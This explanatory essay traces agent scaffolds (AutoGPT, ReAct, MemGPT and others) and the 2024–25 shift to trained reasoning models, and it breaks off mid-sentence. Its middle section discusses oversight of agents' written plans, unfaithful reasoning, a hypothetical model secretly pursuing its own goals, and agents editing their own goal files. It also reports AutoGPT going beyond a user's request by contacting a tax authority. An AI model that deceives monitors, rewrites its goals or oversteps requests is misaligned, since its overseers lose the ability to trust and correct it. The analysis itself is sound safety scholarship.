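# How planning, tool use and memory moved from agent scaffolds into trained model weights

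## What agent scaffolds did for language models in 2023

A language model agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to choose actions such as searching the web, editing a file or running code. The model receives the result of each action as text before it chooses the next. The first widely used agents appeared in the spring of 2023. Their developers put ordinary software, called a *scaffold*, around models that companies had already built to write text, without training new ones. The scaffold prompts the model, runs its tool calls, stores its state and determines what happens next. (Most writing from 2026 calls it a "harness".) From 2024 on, developers trained models to make many of the scaffold's choices themselves. How much this changed agents, and whether people can still read and correct the newer ones, depends on what the scaffold had been doing.

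### The model on its own

A language model takes text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set during training. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so a model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It can draw only on its weights and its current input text, whose maximum length is called the *context window*. Context windows were small in 2023. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) estimated that GPT-4 at its release had room for about 140 short chat messages, and the open model Llama 2 for about 60.

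Huyen (2025), in a guide to agents, notes that a model by itself can typically perform a single action, which for a language model is generating text. It can write "search for flights to Lisbon", but writing this does not run the search. Another program has to recognise the text as a request, run the search, paste the results into the context window and call the model again. This cycle of proposed action, execution and returned result is the *agent loop*.

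In machine learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes it as `π(a | c)`, the probability of action *a* given the context *c*, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. A language model already fits this definition, since it gives probabilities for the next output given the text up to that point. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) improves a policy by trial. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make well-scored attempts more likely. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents have changed, describes this as searching for the weights θ that maximise the expected reward `E[R(τ)]` over attempts τ that the model itself generates.

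Companies already used RL on their chat models in 2023, but mostly to make single replies match what human raters preferred. Agent scaffolds did not change the model's weights. They worked only by controlling what text went into the model and what happened to the text that came out.

### Planning

Weng (2023) divided a language-model agent into a central model and the planning, memory and tool use around it, and this division became standard. Planning attracted the most attention in the first months.

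AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, had a simple design. Its documentation describes it as letting a language model decide what to do over and over while feeding the results back into the prompt. The user typed in a goal, the model broke it into smaller tasks, and the program kept calling the model until the work was finished or somebody stopped it.

BabyAGI, from the same weeks, shows the division of labour between model and program more plainly because the script is so short. Nakajima, its author, counted 140 lines, of which 105 were code. According to its description, the script ran an infinite loop that took the first task from a list, sent it to the model with some context, stored the result, had the model write new tasks based on that result, and had it reorder the list. Execution, task creation and prioritisation each had a separate prompt.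 The model supplied the content of every task, while the program maintained the list, started a new round of planning after every result, and kept the loop running indefinitely.

Fortune (2023) reported that Nakajima, an investor new to the code-sharing site GitHub, had published a version of BabyAGI that did not execute its responses. A task such as "book the hotel" therefore produced only a paragraph about booking the hotel. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, written for a popular library of agent components, describes an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks".

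*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) took a more careful approach to planning. Language models generate text one token at a time from left to right, with no separate step for comparing alternatives or backing out of a bad start. *Tree of Thoughts* added a search outside the model, of the kind chess programs use. The program prompts the model for several candidate next steps, prompts it again to rate each one, keeps the best few and repeats.

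Yao and colleagues tested their scaffold mainly on the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The scaffold split each game into three steps of one equation each. At every step, GPT-4 proposed equations and rated whether the remaining numbers could reach 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times per candidate, and the program kept the five best candidates. GPT-4 solved 74 percent of 100 hard games this way, compared with 4 percent using chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its working before the answer. About 60 percent of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first equation, which the model could not go back and change. Part of the scaffold's gain came from calling the model many times per game, but chain-of-thought prompting still reached only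 49 percent when it was given 100 tries at each game and any success counted.

GPT-4 supplied the knowledge of which numbers look promising in this system, but people designed the search. They had to decide in advance that the game has three steps, that five candidates are enough and that three ratings make a reliable score, and they had to make such decisions again for crosswords.

### Tool use

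ReAct, short for "reason and act", gave tool use the form that most later agents adopted. It took an agent that can perform a set of actions and added another kind of action, writing a sentence of reasoning called a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the context, but it lengthens the context and so affects what the model is likely to output next. The scaffold repeats a cycle of Thought, Action and Observation. The model writes a thought and an action, then the program carries out the action and adds the result as an observation.

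For question answering, the model had three actions. `search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, `lookup` found the next sentence on that page containing a given string, and `finish` submitted an answer. The model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, was not specially trained to use them. It picked up the format from worked examples that the researchers had written by hand at the top of the prompt, six for one set of questions and three for another. The program limited the model to seven or five steps, depending on the question set.

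ReAct's results were mixed on questions and better on tasks with many actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, ReAct got 27.4 percent right, slightly below the 29.4 percent for chain-of-thought prompting without search. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving objects around a house, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 percent of games. The best prompt with actions but no thoughts succeeded in 45 percent, and an earlier agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task succeeded in 37 percent.

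Even this early scaffold sometimes let the model decide when to reason, which matters for what came later. On the question sets, the examples in the prompt forced a thought before every action, but in the household game, Yao and colleagues let the model choose when to generate thoughts.

### Memory

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, all run by the model behind ChatGPT. A character that lives for days accumulates far more experience than a context window can hold, so the program kept a *memory stream* for each one, a running list of dated observations in plain English ("The refrigerator is empty"). Before each model call it picked out the entries that seemed to matter, using a score:

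`score = recency + importance + relevance`

The program scores each memory entry for recency, importance and relevance. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the entry, so after a day it stands at about 89 percent. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model assigned when the entry was new, with brushing teeth at the low end and a break-up at the high end. Relevance measures how close the entry is in meaning to the present situation, by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the two texts. The program rescales each score to run from 0 to 1, adds the three with equal weight and puts as many of the top entries into the prompt as fit. Suppose a café owner walks by. This morning's breakfast scores 1.0 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, while a two-day-old promise to help decorate the café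 scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The promise ranks higher, with a total of 2.1 against 1.2 for the breakfast.

The formula is crude, and it lasted. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems based on retrieval still use it.

The program also ran two routines that used the stream. When the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program had the model pose three questions about the latest 100 entries and write general conclusions, which were added to the stream as "reflections". The program also had the model plan each character's day in five to eight broad chunks, then break these down into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues found that without the plan, a character called Klaus would eat lunch at noon, half past twelve and again at one, because lunch is plausible at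 each of those times.

MemGPT let the model do some of the retrieving that the program had done alone in the town. It borrows from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger than it is by moving data between fast memory and disk. In MemGPT, the context window serves as the fast memory and two databases serve as the disk, one holding every past message and the other holding documents and notes. The model moves material between the window and the databases by writing function calls. When the window is about 70 percent full, the program inserts a warning so the model can save what it needs. At 100 percent, the program evicts a batch of old messages (half a window's worth, for example) and replaces them with a summary. The evicted messages stay in the message database, where the model can search for them.

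Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about something said in one of five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1 percent correctly when given a summary of those conversations and 92.5 percent with MemGPT. The comparison slightly favors MemGPT, since the summary may have left out the fact in question. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 66.9 percent with the same databases and functions, so the quality of this kind of memory also depends on the model that chooses what to look up.

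### Booking a trip with a 2023 scaffold

The following example traces a request to book a return flight from Boston to Lisbon for under 900 dollars, in time for a meeting. Every part of the process comes from one of the systems just described, though no single system in 2023 worked exactly this way. Saying that the model decides a step means only that the step depends on the text the model generates.

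| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program puts the goal, a list of commands and the required reply format into the context window. | Program |
| 2 | The model writes a task list: find dates, compare fares, book. | Program requires a list; model fills it in |
| 3 | The program takes the top task, adds the stored notes that score highest and calls the model. | Program |
| 4 | The model writes a thought about midweek fares and a search command. | Model |
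| 5 | The program picks the command out of the reply, runs the search and pastes in the first few results. | Program |
| 6 | The cheapest flight lands after the meeting starts. The model writes a new search for the day before. | Model |
| 7 | The window is 70 percent full. The program inserts a warning, and the model saves the two best fares to a file. | Program sets the moment; model picks the content |
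| 8 | The model writes a purchase command. The program holds it and asks the user. | Model proposes; user decides |
| 9 | The model writes a "task completed" command and the program exits. Failing that, the program stops at its step limit. | Model, or program at the limit |

The last step follows AutoGPT. According to a technical walkthrough by sudoapps, AutoGPT parsed each command out of the model's reply, and one of the available commands was "task_completed".

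The model supplied all the knowledge about flights and meetings, so if it had missed the clash at step 6, the program would not have caught it. But the program limited what information the model had to work with. If the scoring formula at step 3 had ranked the note about the meeting too low, the model would have booked the cheaper flight, and its written reasoning would still have looked sensible.

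### Pipeline and model-native agents

Sang and colleagues turn this division of labour into a pair of definitions. In a *pipeline-based* agent, the action comes from an external procedure applied to the model's policy:

`a = f_pipeline(π_θ)`

Here `π_θ` is the policy that the weights θ produce, and `f_pipeline` is whatever people have built around it. They count prompts as part of the pipeline along with code, so ReAct's handwritten examples belong to *f* just as much as its step limit does. In a *model-native* agent, the agent's policy and the model's policy are the same thing:

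`π_agent ≡ π_θ`

The model has learned in training to go from a situation straight to an action, and nothing outside it reshapes the choice.

By this standard all the systems above are pipelines, including MemGPT. The MemGPT paper describes the model's memory edits as "entirely self-directed", but the model relied on long instructions in the prompt about what the databases were and how to use them. The definitions also suggest a test, which is to remove the instructions, the examples or the search procedure. If the behaviour survives, the model has *internalized* the decision.

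The second equation can hold for an agent's choices, but not for everything a scaffold does. No set of weights contains a flight database, and a model that makes every choice itself still needs a program to run the search.

### Decision, equipment and enforcement

The scaffold's work can be divided into three parts. *Decisions* are choices about what to do next, such as whether to search, what to save and when to stop. *Equipment* carries out those choices, and includes the search engine, the file or the database of old messages. *Enforcement* is what the program forbids or holds back, whatever the model outputs.

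AutoGPT enforced several limits on its agent. By default, the user had to authorise every action. AutoGPT's user guide also describes a folder outside which the agent could not read or write files, a cap on the number of steps it would run unattended, and a setting that disabled commands by name, so that they would not run even if the model requested them. The `--constraint` option in the same guide is not enforced in this way. It adds a sentence to the prompt, which the model may not follow.

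de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, builds this difference into a definition. To count as a harness, a system needs a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters the context window, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. He calls polite instruction the weakest of controls. The strongest is probably to leave the dangerous equipment out. ReAct's shopping agent could press "buy" as often as it liked, because the shop was a research copy with nothing for sale.

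Each part can change independently of the others. Training can teach a model when to search without changing the search engine or the approval prompt. Enforcement can also be removed without any training. AutoGPT users could turn off step-by-step approval by typing `--continuous`, an option the guide advised against. How tightly an agent is controlled therefore can't be inferred just from how much it decides for itself or how elaborate its scaffold is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that agents of this type would be safer, but mostly because the program kept the agent's goals and plans in files that people could read.

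### Why the agents of 2023 often failed

Many agents got stuck. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA by hand and attributed 47 percent to faulty reasoning, which often included the model repeating the same thought and action in a loop. Another 23 percent came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Most of the rest were correct answers that did not match the official wording. *Some Notes of LLM Agents*, leopoldblog's summary of Weng's post, lists familiar complaints: the context window ran out, plans did not adapt to unexpected errors, and the model broke the reply format that the program needed to find the command.

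Memory failures were harder to notice. The characters in Park's town sometimes failed to retrieve the relevant entry, or embellished the one they retrieved. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that when MemGPT-style paging evicts the wrong record, the answer gets slightly worse without any error message, and the model cannot detect that the missing fact is in storage.

These faults had a common cause, which was that nobody had trained the models to work as agents. Sang and colleagues argue that ordinary text contains many questions and answers but few complete records of somebody working through a long task step by step. A prompt full of worked examples makes the model likely to produce such a record but does not teach it why the steps work, so the behaviour should hold up on tasks close to the examples and fail on tasks less like them. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct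 Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports much the same from experiments on ALFWorld. The gains came mainly from how closely the examples resembled the task, and changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms could undo them. ReAct's own results are consistent with this. Its six prompts for each type of household task used the same three examples, two at a time and in varying order, and the success rate ranged from 48 to 71 percent.

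ReAct also included a small experiment in training the agent's behavior into model weights. It trained smaller models to reproduce 3,000 of the agent's own successful runs, including the thoughts and actions. Before that training, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on the smaller models. Afterwards it was the best of the four, and a trained model with 8 billion weights outperformed every prompting method on a model nearly eight times its size.

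## The 2023 argument that scaffolded agents would be readable and safer

The agents of 2023 kept their goals and plans in plain English, and several writers saw this as a way around some of the hardest problems in AI safety. In April, within weeks of AutoGPT's release, Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, predicted that such agents would be very easy to interpret because they "think in English". The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) made the most developed case in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, arguing that such agents make humans much less likely to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean an agent that can form and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They call a disaster caused by losing control of such an agent a *misalignment catastrophe*, and they set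 aside disasters that people deliberately cause with AI.

### Goals, beliefs and plans as sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini define a language agent as much by its files as by its model. The files hold English sentences that serve as the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. Their main example is Park's simulated town, where each character starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. One character, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking other residents for votes.

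A sentence stored as a goal works as one because the program includes it whenever it prompts the model for a plan. A person can open the file to see what the agent is pursuing and edit it to change the goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that *folk psychology*, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires, will predict what these agents do. In the published version, they add that this doesn't require the agents to have real beliefs or desires, as long as they behave as if they did.

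### Three problems that written goals were meant to ease

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe three things that can go wrong when developers train a system towards a goal expressed as a mathematical function, such as a reward.

*Reward misspecification* means the reward function does not capture what the developer wanted. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The robot learned to flip the red brick over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. With a language agent, the developer would write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's general knowledge to rule out flipping.

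In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a game with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a game with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Opening chests requires keys, so rewarding it also rewards collecting keys, and training can make the agent pursue keys for their own sake. A language agent told to open chests and that keys are useful for this should collect only the keys it needs. One reader of the paper gave GPT-4 the problem and explained that any key opens any chest and works only once. GPT-4 then described taking just two keys. This is weak evidence, since describing a sensible plan is easier than following one through a long game.

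*Uninterpretability* means that people cannot tell why a system acts as it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example is Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained to play games, handle images and produce text. It has only weights, with no file of goals that people could read. They concede that the language model inside a language agent is just as opaque, but they compare it to a person's neurons. People can usually explain each other's decisions without any neuroscience, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent's written plans explain its actions at the same level.

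Their own examples show a weakness in the first two parts of the argument. They note that training on human approval has produced language models that tailor answers to what users seem to believe, and that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, explained how to steal without getting caught. They treat these as cases of misspecified reward and misgeneralized goals. The language agents they recommended were built around models trained in similar ways. Writing an agent's goal in English removes the need for a reward function for that goal, but the model still has whatever tendencies its training gave it.

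### The probability calculation

To estimate how much safer language agents would make AGI, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith broke the risk into six propositions. Two drop out once one assumes that AGI exists, and each of the other four has a probability that takes the earlier ones as given. Multiplying them gives the risk:

`0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10`

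Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately", and do not change the fourth. They quantified these terms in two ways. In the first, a very substantial reduction divides the probability by ten and a moderate one halves it. In the second, the reductions are 50 percent and 25 percent respectively.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
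|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than AGI that performs similarly without that safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 2. Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| 3. This grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 4. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
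| Risk of misalignment catastrophe, given AGI | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The two results differ by a factor of nearly 40, and neither is based on measurements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer them as illustrations and say they find precise probabilities hard to assign. Their overall estimate, a reduction of about one order of magnitude, lies between the two. The figures also include a guess that developers will mostly build language agents, since a safe design reduces risk only if they use it.

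Goals that are easy to specify lower the first two rows in the table. Readable plans lower the third, because people, or a weaker AI system checking automatically, could detect an agent that was planning to seek power and shut it down. If goals stayed easy to specify but plans became unreadable, the third row would return to 0.4, and the risk would rise from 0.05 to about 0.5 percent with the large reductions, or from 1.9 to about 3.7 percent with the modest ones. If plans stayed readable but goals became hard to specify, the risk would be about 1 percent with the large reductions and 4.9 percent with the modest ones. A single change in how developers build agents could undo the reductions from both, which would bring the risk back to Carlsmith's 10 percent.

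### Three places agency can come from

In *On the future of language models*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 December, Cotton-Barratt (2023) reached a similar conclusion by asking where an agent's agency comes from. A model trained only to predict text is not obviously an agent, so if a system built from it pursues goals, something else must have made the system an agent. Cotton-Barratt gives three possible sources of agency, which can combine.

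The first is imitation. The training text includes many people pursuing goals, and a model may continue a text as one of them would. Cotton-Barratt considered this mostly a side issue because it seemed unlikely to produce especially competent agents without deliberate effort.

The second source is selection by training. If developers adjust the weights until a system does well at a task, and pursuing goals helps with that task, they may be selecting for goal pursuit without specifying the goals. Cotton-Barratt called this scary. It is the classic worry about *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a system that pursues its own goals, which by default nobody would understand.

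With the third, people build the agency into a scaffold. Cotton-Barratt thought this promising because the design itself makes the agent transparent. People have *read access* to what Cotton-Barratt calls the system's conscious thoughts, since it works through and criticises its plans in text. They also have *write access* to its goals, since the goal and every subgoal exist as text that the scaffold passes along. The process that produces each piece of text remains opaque, but it may be much less agent-like than the whole system.

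Cotton-Barratt thought it fine, and probably good, to train a model to give helpful and truthful answers to particular requests, but argued that developers should not train it to be effective at bringing about large results in the world. In this view, high-level agency should come only from the scaffold, as far as possible. Testing many scaffold designs on a wide variety of tasks seemed acceptable, but testing many on one fixed task could select for a design that pursues the task in ways not visible in its messages.

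Cotton-Barratt expected developers to combine scaffolds with further training by default, and warned that if the top-level agency came from the training, the system might have reasons to misrepresent its own thoughts. People could then trust the readable text less, because a scaffold can print every plan in English while running a model whose training favours some other outcome.

Readers contested parts of this scheme in comments on *On the future of language models*. One argued that imitation mattered, because a model that reliably imitated capable humans, such as Stalin, would also imitate their faults. Another found the split between scaffolding and training too coarse, because a model trained to suggest steps in a mathematical proof, which a separate program then checks, raises no worry about hidden goals. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such training differs from the kind that adds agency.

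### The bitter lesson

One challenge to the advice to keep agency out of training was the *bitter lesson*, a well-known observation about AI research by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Over 70 years, researchers repeatedly improved their systems by building in human knowledge, and general methods that used more computation repeatedly overtook those systems. A handwritten scaffold encodes human knowledge about how to plan and remember. If the pattern holds, agents trained as a whole for success will outperform agents that people assemble from readable parts.

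Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that transparency could be lost if the scaffold became too complicated for people to follow, or if its parts drifted away from ordinary English towards a more efficient code. Cotton-Barratt also conceded that an agent optimized purely for performance would probably not have transparent internals.

There were still reasons to hope that agents would remain readable. Developers can also put more computation into transparent designs, for instance by having language models propose readable scaffolds and then testing them. Early design choices can last even when they are not the best ones, as DNA has in biology. Researchers could require transparency while they search for better designs and accept some loss of efficiency. If agents did develop their own code, people could maintain tools to translate it. If no human could follow a very advanced system's thoughts, a slightly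 weaker system might still check it, and a weaker one could check that system in turn, down to a level people understand. These arguments make it plausible that readable agents could stay competitive, but a company would still have little reason to choose one if a less readable agent worked better.

Colognese (2023), in *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems*, had described in May how the objectives of such agents could be monitored. An overseer can read everything that passes between the model calls, the memory and the tools. An agent that pursues an objective over many calls has to pass information about it through these channels, because each call starts afresh, so oversight fails only if that information is disguised. Colognese saw no reason to expect this by default. But if developers optimized the whole system for results, the messages between calls might become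 efficient but unreadable. GPT-4 already seemed able to compress a prompt and expand it again. Colognese also expected that agents of this kind would need such optimization to stay competitive.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were more confident that readable agents would prevail. They expected language agents to be more capable than their rivals, easier to use and more attractive to governments, companies and customers who want explanations. They conceded that agents trained by reinforcement might be better at tasks that call for know-how or experimentation, and that this would draw investment towards reinforcement learning. As a compromise, they suggested keeping planning in readable text and using reinforcement learning only in modules for narrow skills, such as handling a particular tool.

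### Objections to the readable text

Critics questioned whether the sentences in an agent's files mean what they appear to mean. One reader imagined a version of BabyAGI that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it on retrieval, so its task list would be readable English but misleading. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that any particular agent's code reveals how to translate its files, so someone who knows the program can still read the agent. This reply works for distortions introduced by the program, but the code would not reveal a distortion inside the model.

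There was some evidence that models can read words in unexpected ways. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had found "glitch tokens", strings of text that made some GPT-3 models behave erratically, although later models did not react to them. Offensive or malicious text in the training data might similarly make a model react badly to a harmless-looking phrase. A few hours of deliberate searching in a simple scaffold found no such phrase, so in 2023 the danger to agents remained hypothetical.

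A more direct challenge was that a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts that hinted at an answer, for example by including "I think the answer is (B)". The models sometimes produced reasoning that supported the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint. If an agent's plans were like this, a reader would see a sensible justification and miss the real cause. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the prompts in a language agent would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 gave neither wrong answers nor distorted reasoning when they tried similar prompts on it.

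Neither reply is conclusive. An agent's context fills up with web pages, emails and user remarks, many of which express opinions about what is true or what the agent should do. The GPT-4 check covered one kind of bias in one model, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report no figures for it. Researchers measured the reasoning of later models much more thoroughly.

### A model with goals of its own

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed its own goals. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals instead. They thought this would be very hard for a model inside a language agent, because the model isn't told that its outputs drive an agent or how the agent's program works. It would therefore have no reason to mislead and wouldn't know how its answers would affect what the agent does. Since its weights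 stay fixed, it would also have to write any long-term plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

They also proposed safeguards. They considered the reasoning of a model like GPT-4 good enough already and less worrying than a stronger model's, so developers could keep such a model and improve agents with longer memories and better tools. A trusted model could grade each plan for danger and block any that failed. The program could also run, for example, ten copies of the model and act only when all ten recommended the same plan. Requiring agreement would do little against a fault in the weights, because every copy would share it.

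Readers disputed the claim that the model would not know its situation. A prompt that lists the obvious solutions to a problem and explains why each has failed strongly suggests that a program is calling the same model in a loop. A model also might not need to store a secret plan, because similar prompts could lead it to work out the same plan again each time. Kirk-Giannini answered that GPT-4 handles prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and retains no memory of them. To misuse an agent, it would have to recognise the few prompts that come from agents, form a plan to manipulate one of those agents, and preserve the plan between calls without an observer noticing.

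The most important exchange was about training. One reader predicted that developers would train special versions of language models to act as agents, since they had no reason to use the same model for short conversations and for autonomous work. This training would in effect inform the model that it was part of an agent, and would bring back goal misgeneralization. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained this way and left to operate by itself was "something quite different from a language agent". He added that the paper claimed only that some ways of building agents are safer, so the existence of less safe ways did not refute it. The reader answered that the less safe ways still mattered for the probability estimate, which assumed that the safer kind would become the usual one. The reader has the better point, because the figures of 0.05 and 1.9 percent depend on what developers go on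 to build, and the reply protects only the claim about the design.

### Questions about competence and control

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, posted four questions under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's forum version of the argument. Dai first asked how much an agent would lose by planning only from text, since human planners also draw on beliefs and desires they can't put into words. The second question was whether, when the world changes and the model lacks a concept it needs, everyone must wait for humans to invent the concept and write enough about it to train a new model. Paul Christiano, who had earlier proposed building a capable system out of many calls to a weaker one, worried about attacks on the underlying model and suggested burdensome defences. Dai asked whether language agents needed the same defences and, if language agents succeeded, how the world would get from there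 to lasting safety.

On the first question, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that human thought may itself use sentence-like representations, and that an agent could attach probabilities to its stored beliefs. They thought retraining could keep up with new concepts, which appear slowly, but that current facts were harder and might require web browsing. They agreed that security matters but considered it equally valuable for every kind of agent. On the last question, they answered that humans and language agents might end up in systematic conflict with agents of other types, but they said little about how that conflict would end.

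An unfamiliar situation could also lead a readable agent to do harm. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent that runs a mining submarine, out of contact with its owners, and discovers intelligent life that the mining harms. They accept that the agent might keep mining. They reply that a human might too, and that the agent would at least leave a readable account of its reasons. But with the submarine out of contact, nobody could read that account in time to intervene.

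An agent given plain instructions can still do things its user didn't ask for. Dan Neidle, a British tax lawyer, reported that he asked AutoGPT only to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, but it also tried to pass the information to the tax authority. Every step may have been readable, but that didn't keep the agent within his request.

Other critics pointed out that if an agent's goals and prompts are in files that people can read and edit, an agent with access to those files can edit them too. This is far easier than working out how to change billions of weights. Scaffolds also spread by copying. Programmers would copy the versions that worked best, and many would care more about earnings than safety, so the most widely used agents might be the ones that pursued their goals most aggressively.

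Yum (2024) accepted the main conclusion but argued that agents that are easier to align are also easier for malicious people to use, so the net effect could be harmful. Kirk-Giannini shared many of these concerns but replied that the paper's claim covered only loss of control. The calculation above therefore leaves out any increase in deliberate misuse.

### Premises that later events could test

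The case for readable agents depended on how developers built agents in 2023, and much of it would fail if they began to build them differently. Its main premises were these:

1. Developers do not train the model end to end on the agent's success. The other premises depend heavily on this one. Training of that kind needs a reward function, which brings back reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization, and it may also change what the model writes in its plans.
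2. The written goals and plans cause the agent's actions, and the model's reasoning does not leave out what really influenced the choice.
3. The model does not know that it is running an agent, or how its outputs affect what the agent does.
4. Anything the agent carries from one step to the next passes through memory that people can read, in ordinary language.
5. A person or a trusted program reads that text in time and can stop the agent.
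6. The model interprets goals and restrictions such as "do not harm humans" as the person who wrote them intended, including in situations that person did not foresee.
7. Agents built this way perform well enough that companies choose them over agents trained as a whole.

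## 2024 to early 2025: planning is trained into reasoning models

Until the autumn of 2024, developers who wanted a language model to work carefully through a hard problem had to rely on methods outside the model, such as putting worked examples in the prompt or using a search program like Tree of Thoughts. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before each answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to break difficult steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes, and switch approach when the current one was not working. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison suggested thinking of o1 as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" prompt.

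The most quoted o1 result came from the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general model, solved 12 percent of the 2024 questions on average, while o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Its accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning from users and did not explain the training algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that scored about as well as o1. Its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described the method in enough detail for others to build on it.

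### Why imitation was not enough

The obvious way to teach a model to plan is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers collect records of good problem solving and adjust the weights until the model tends to reproduce them. Sang and colleagues set out what this would take. If a model reasons before it answers, its chance of giving answer *a* to question *q* depends on every line of reasoning *R* it might write:

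`P(a | q) = Σ P(R | q) × P(a | R, q)`, summed over all R

A model's chance of reaching the answer through a given line of reasoning is the chance that it tries that reasoning multiplied by the chance that the reasoning then leads it to the answer. To learn both steps by imitation, a model needs examples that contain the question, the reasoning and the answer. Ordinary text rarely includes the reasoning, paying people to write it is expensive, and for some complex tasks people can't write it at all. A model can write the reasoning instead, but then the quality of the examples depends on that model.

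Human solutions also leave out much of the work. A textbook proof, for example, rarely includes the approaches that failed first. *DeepSeek-R1* says that fine-tuning data often lacks explicit checking and reflection, and that a model trained to copy human reasoning has little chance to find a better way to reason.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) treat planning as finding a route through a network, where each point is a situation and each link is a permitted move. They assume that the model's next step depends only on its current point and its destination. Under that assumption, they prove that a model trained by imitation takes each next step as often as the training routes did from the same point towards the same destination. Suppose the training routes include Boston–New York–London and London–Madrid–Lisbon.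 A person could join them at London to travel from Boston to Lisbon. But if no training route to Lisbon passes through Boston, the model has no frequency to copy, and the theorem does not limit what it might output.

### What an outcome reward changes

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. A program compares the model's answer with the known correct answer, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nobody has to write out the steps for solving the problem, because the model produces them and the score shows which attempts worked.

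Wang and colleagues prove that *policy gradient*, the basic form of reinforcement learning, is equivalent at each step to fine-tuning the model on its own correct attempts. Its advantage over training on a fixed dataset is that the model keeps producing new successes as it improves, some by routes absent from the original data. They tested both methods on a network of 100 points. Further training on the original routes made a small model worse at journeys it had not seen, while reinforcement learning made it better.

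The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Classical reinforcement learning often starts from random behaviour, and random text would practically never solve an exam question. Sang and colleagues argue that pretraining on ordinary text removes this obstacle, because the model's first attempts already draw on a lot of knowledge.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek used an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which its researchers had introduced in 2024. The usual alternative, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict from a half-written answer how well it will turn out. *DeepSeek-R1* explains why this works poorly for long reasoning: the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO drops the second model and compares several answers to the same question with each other:

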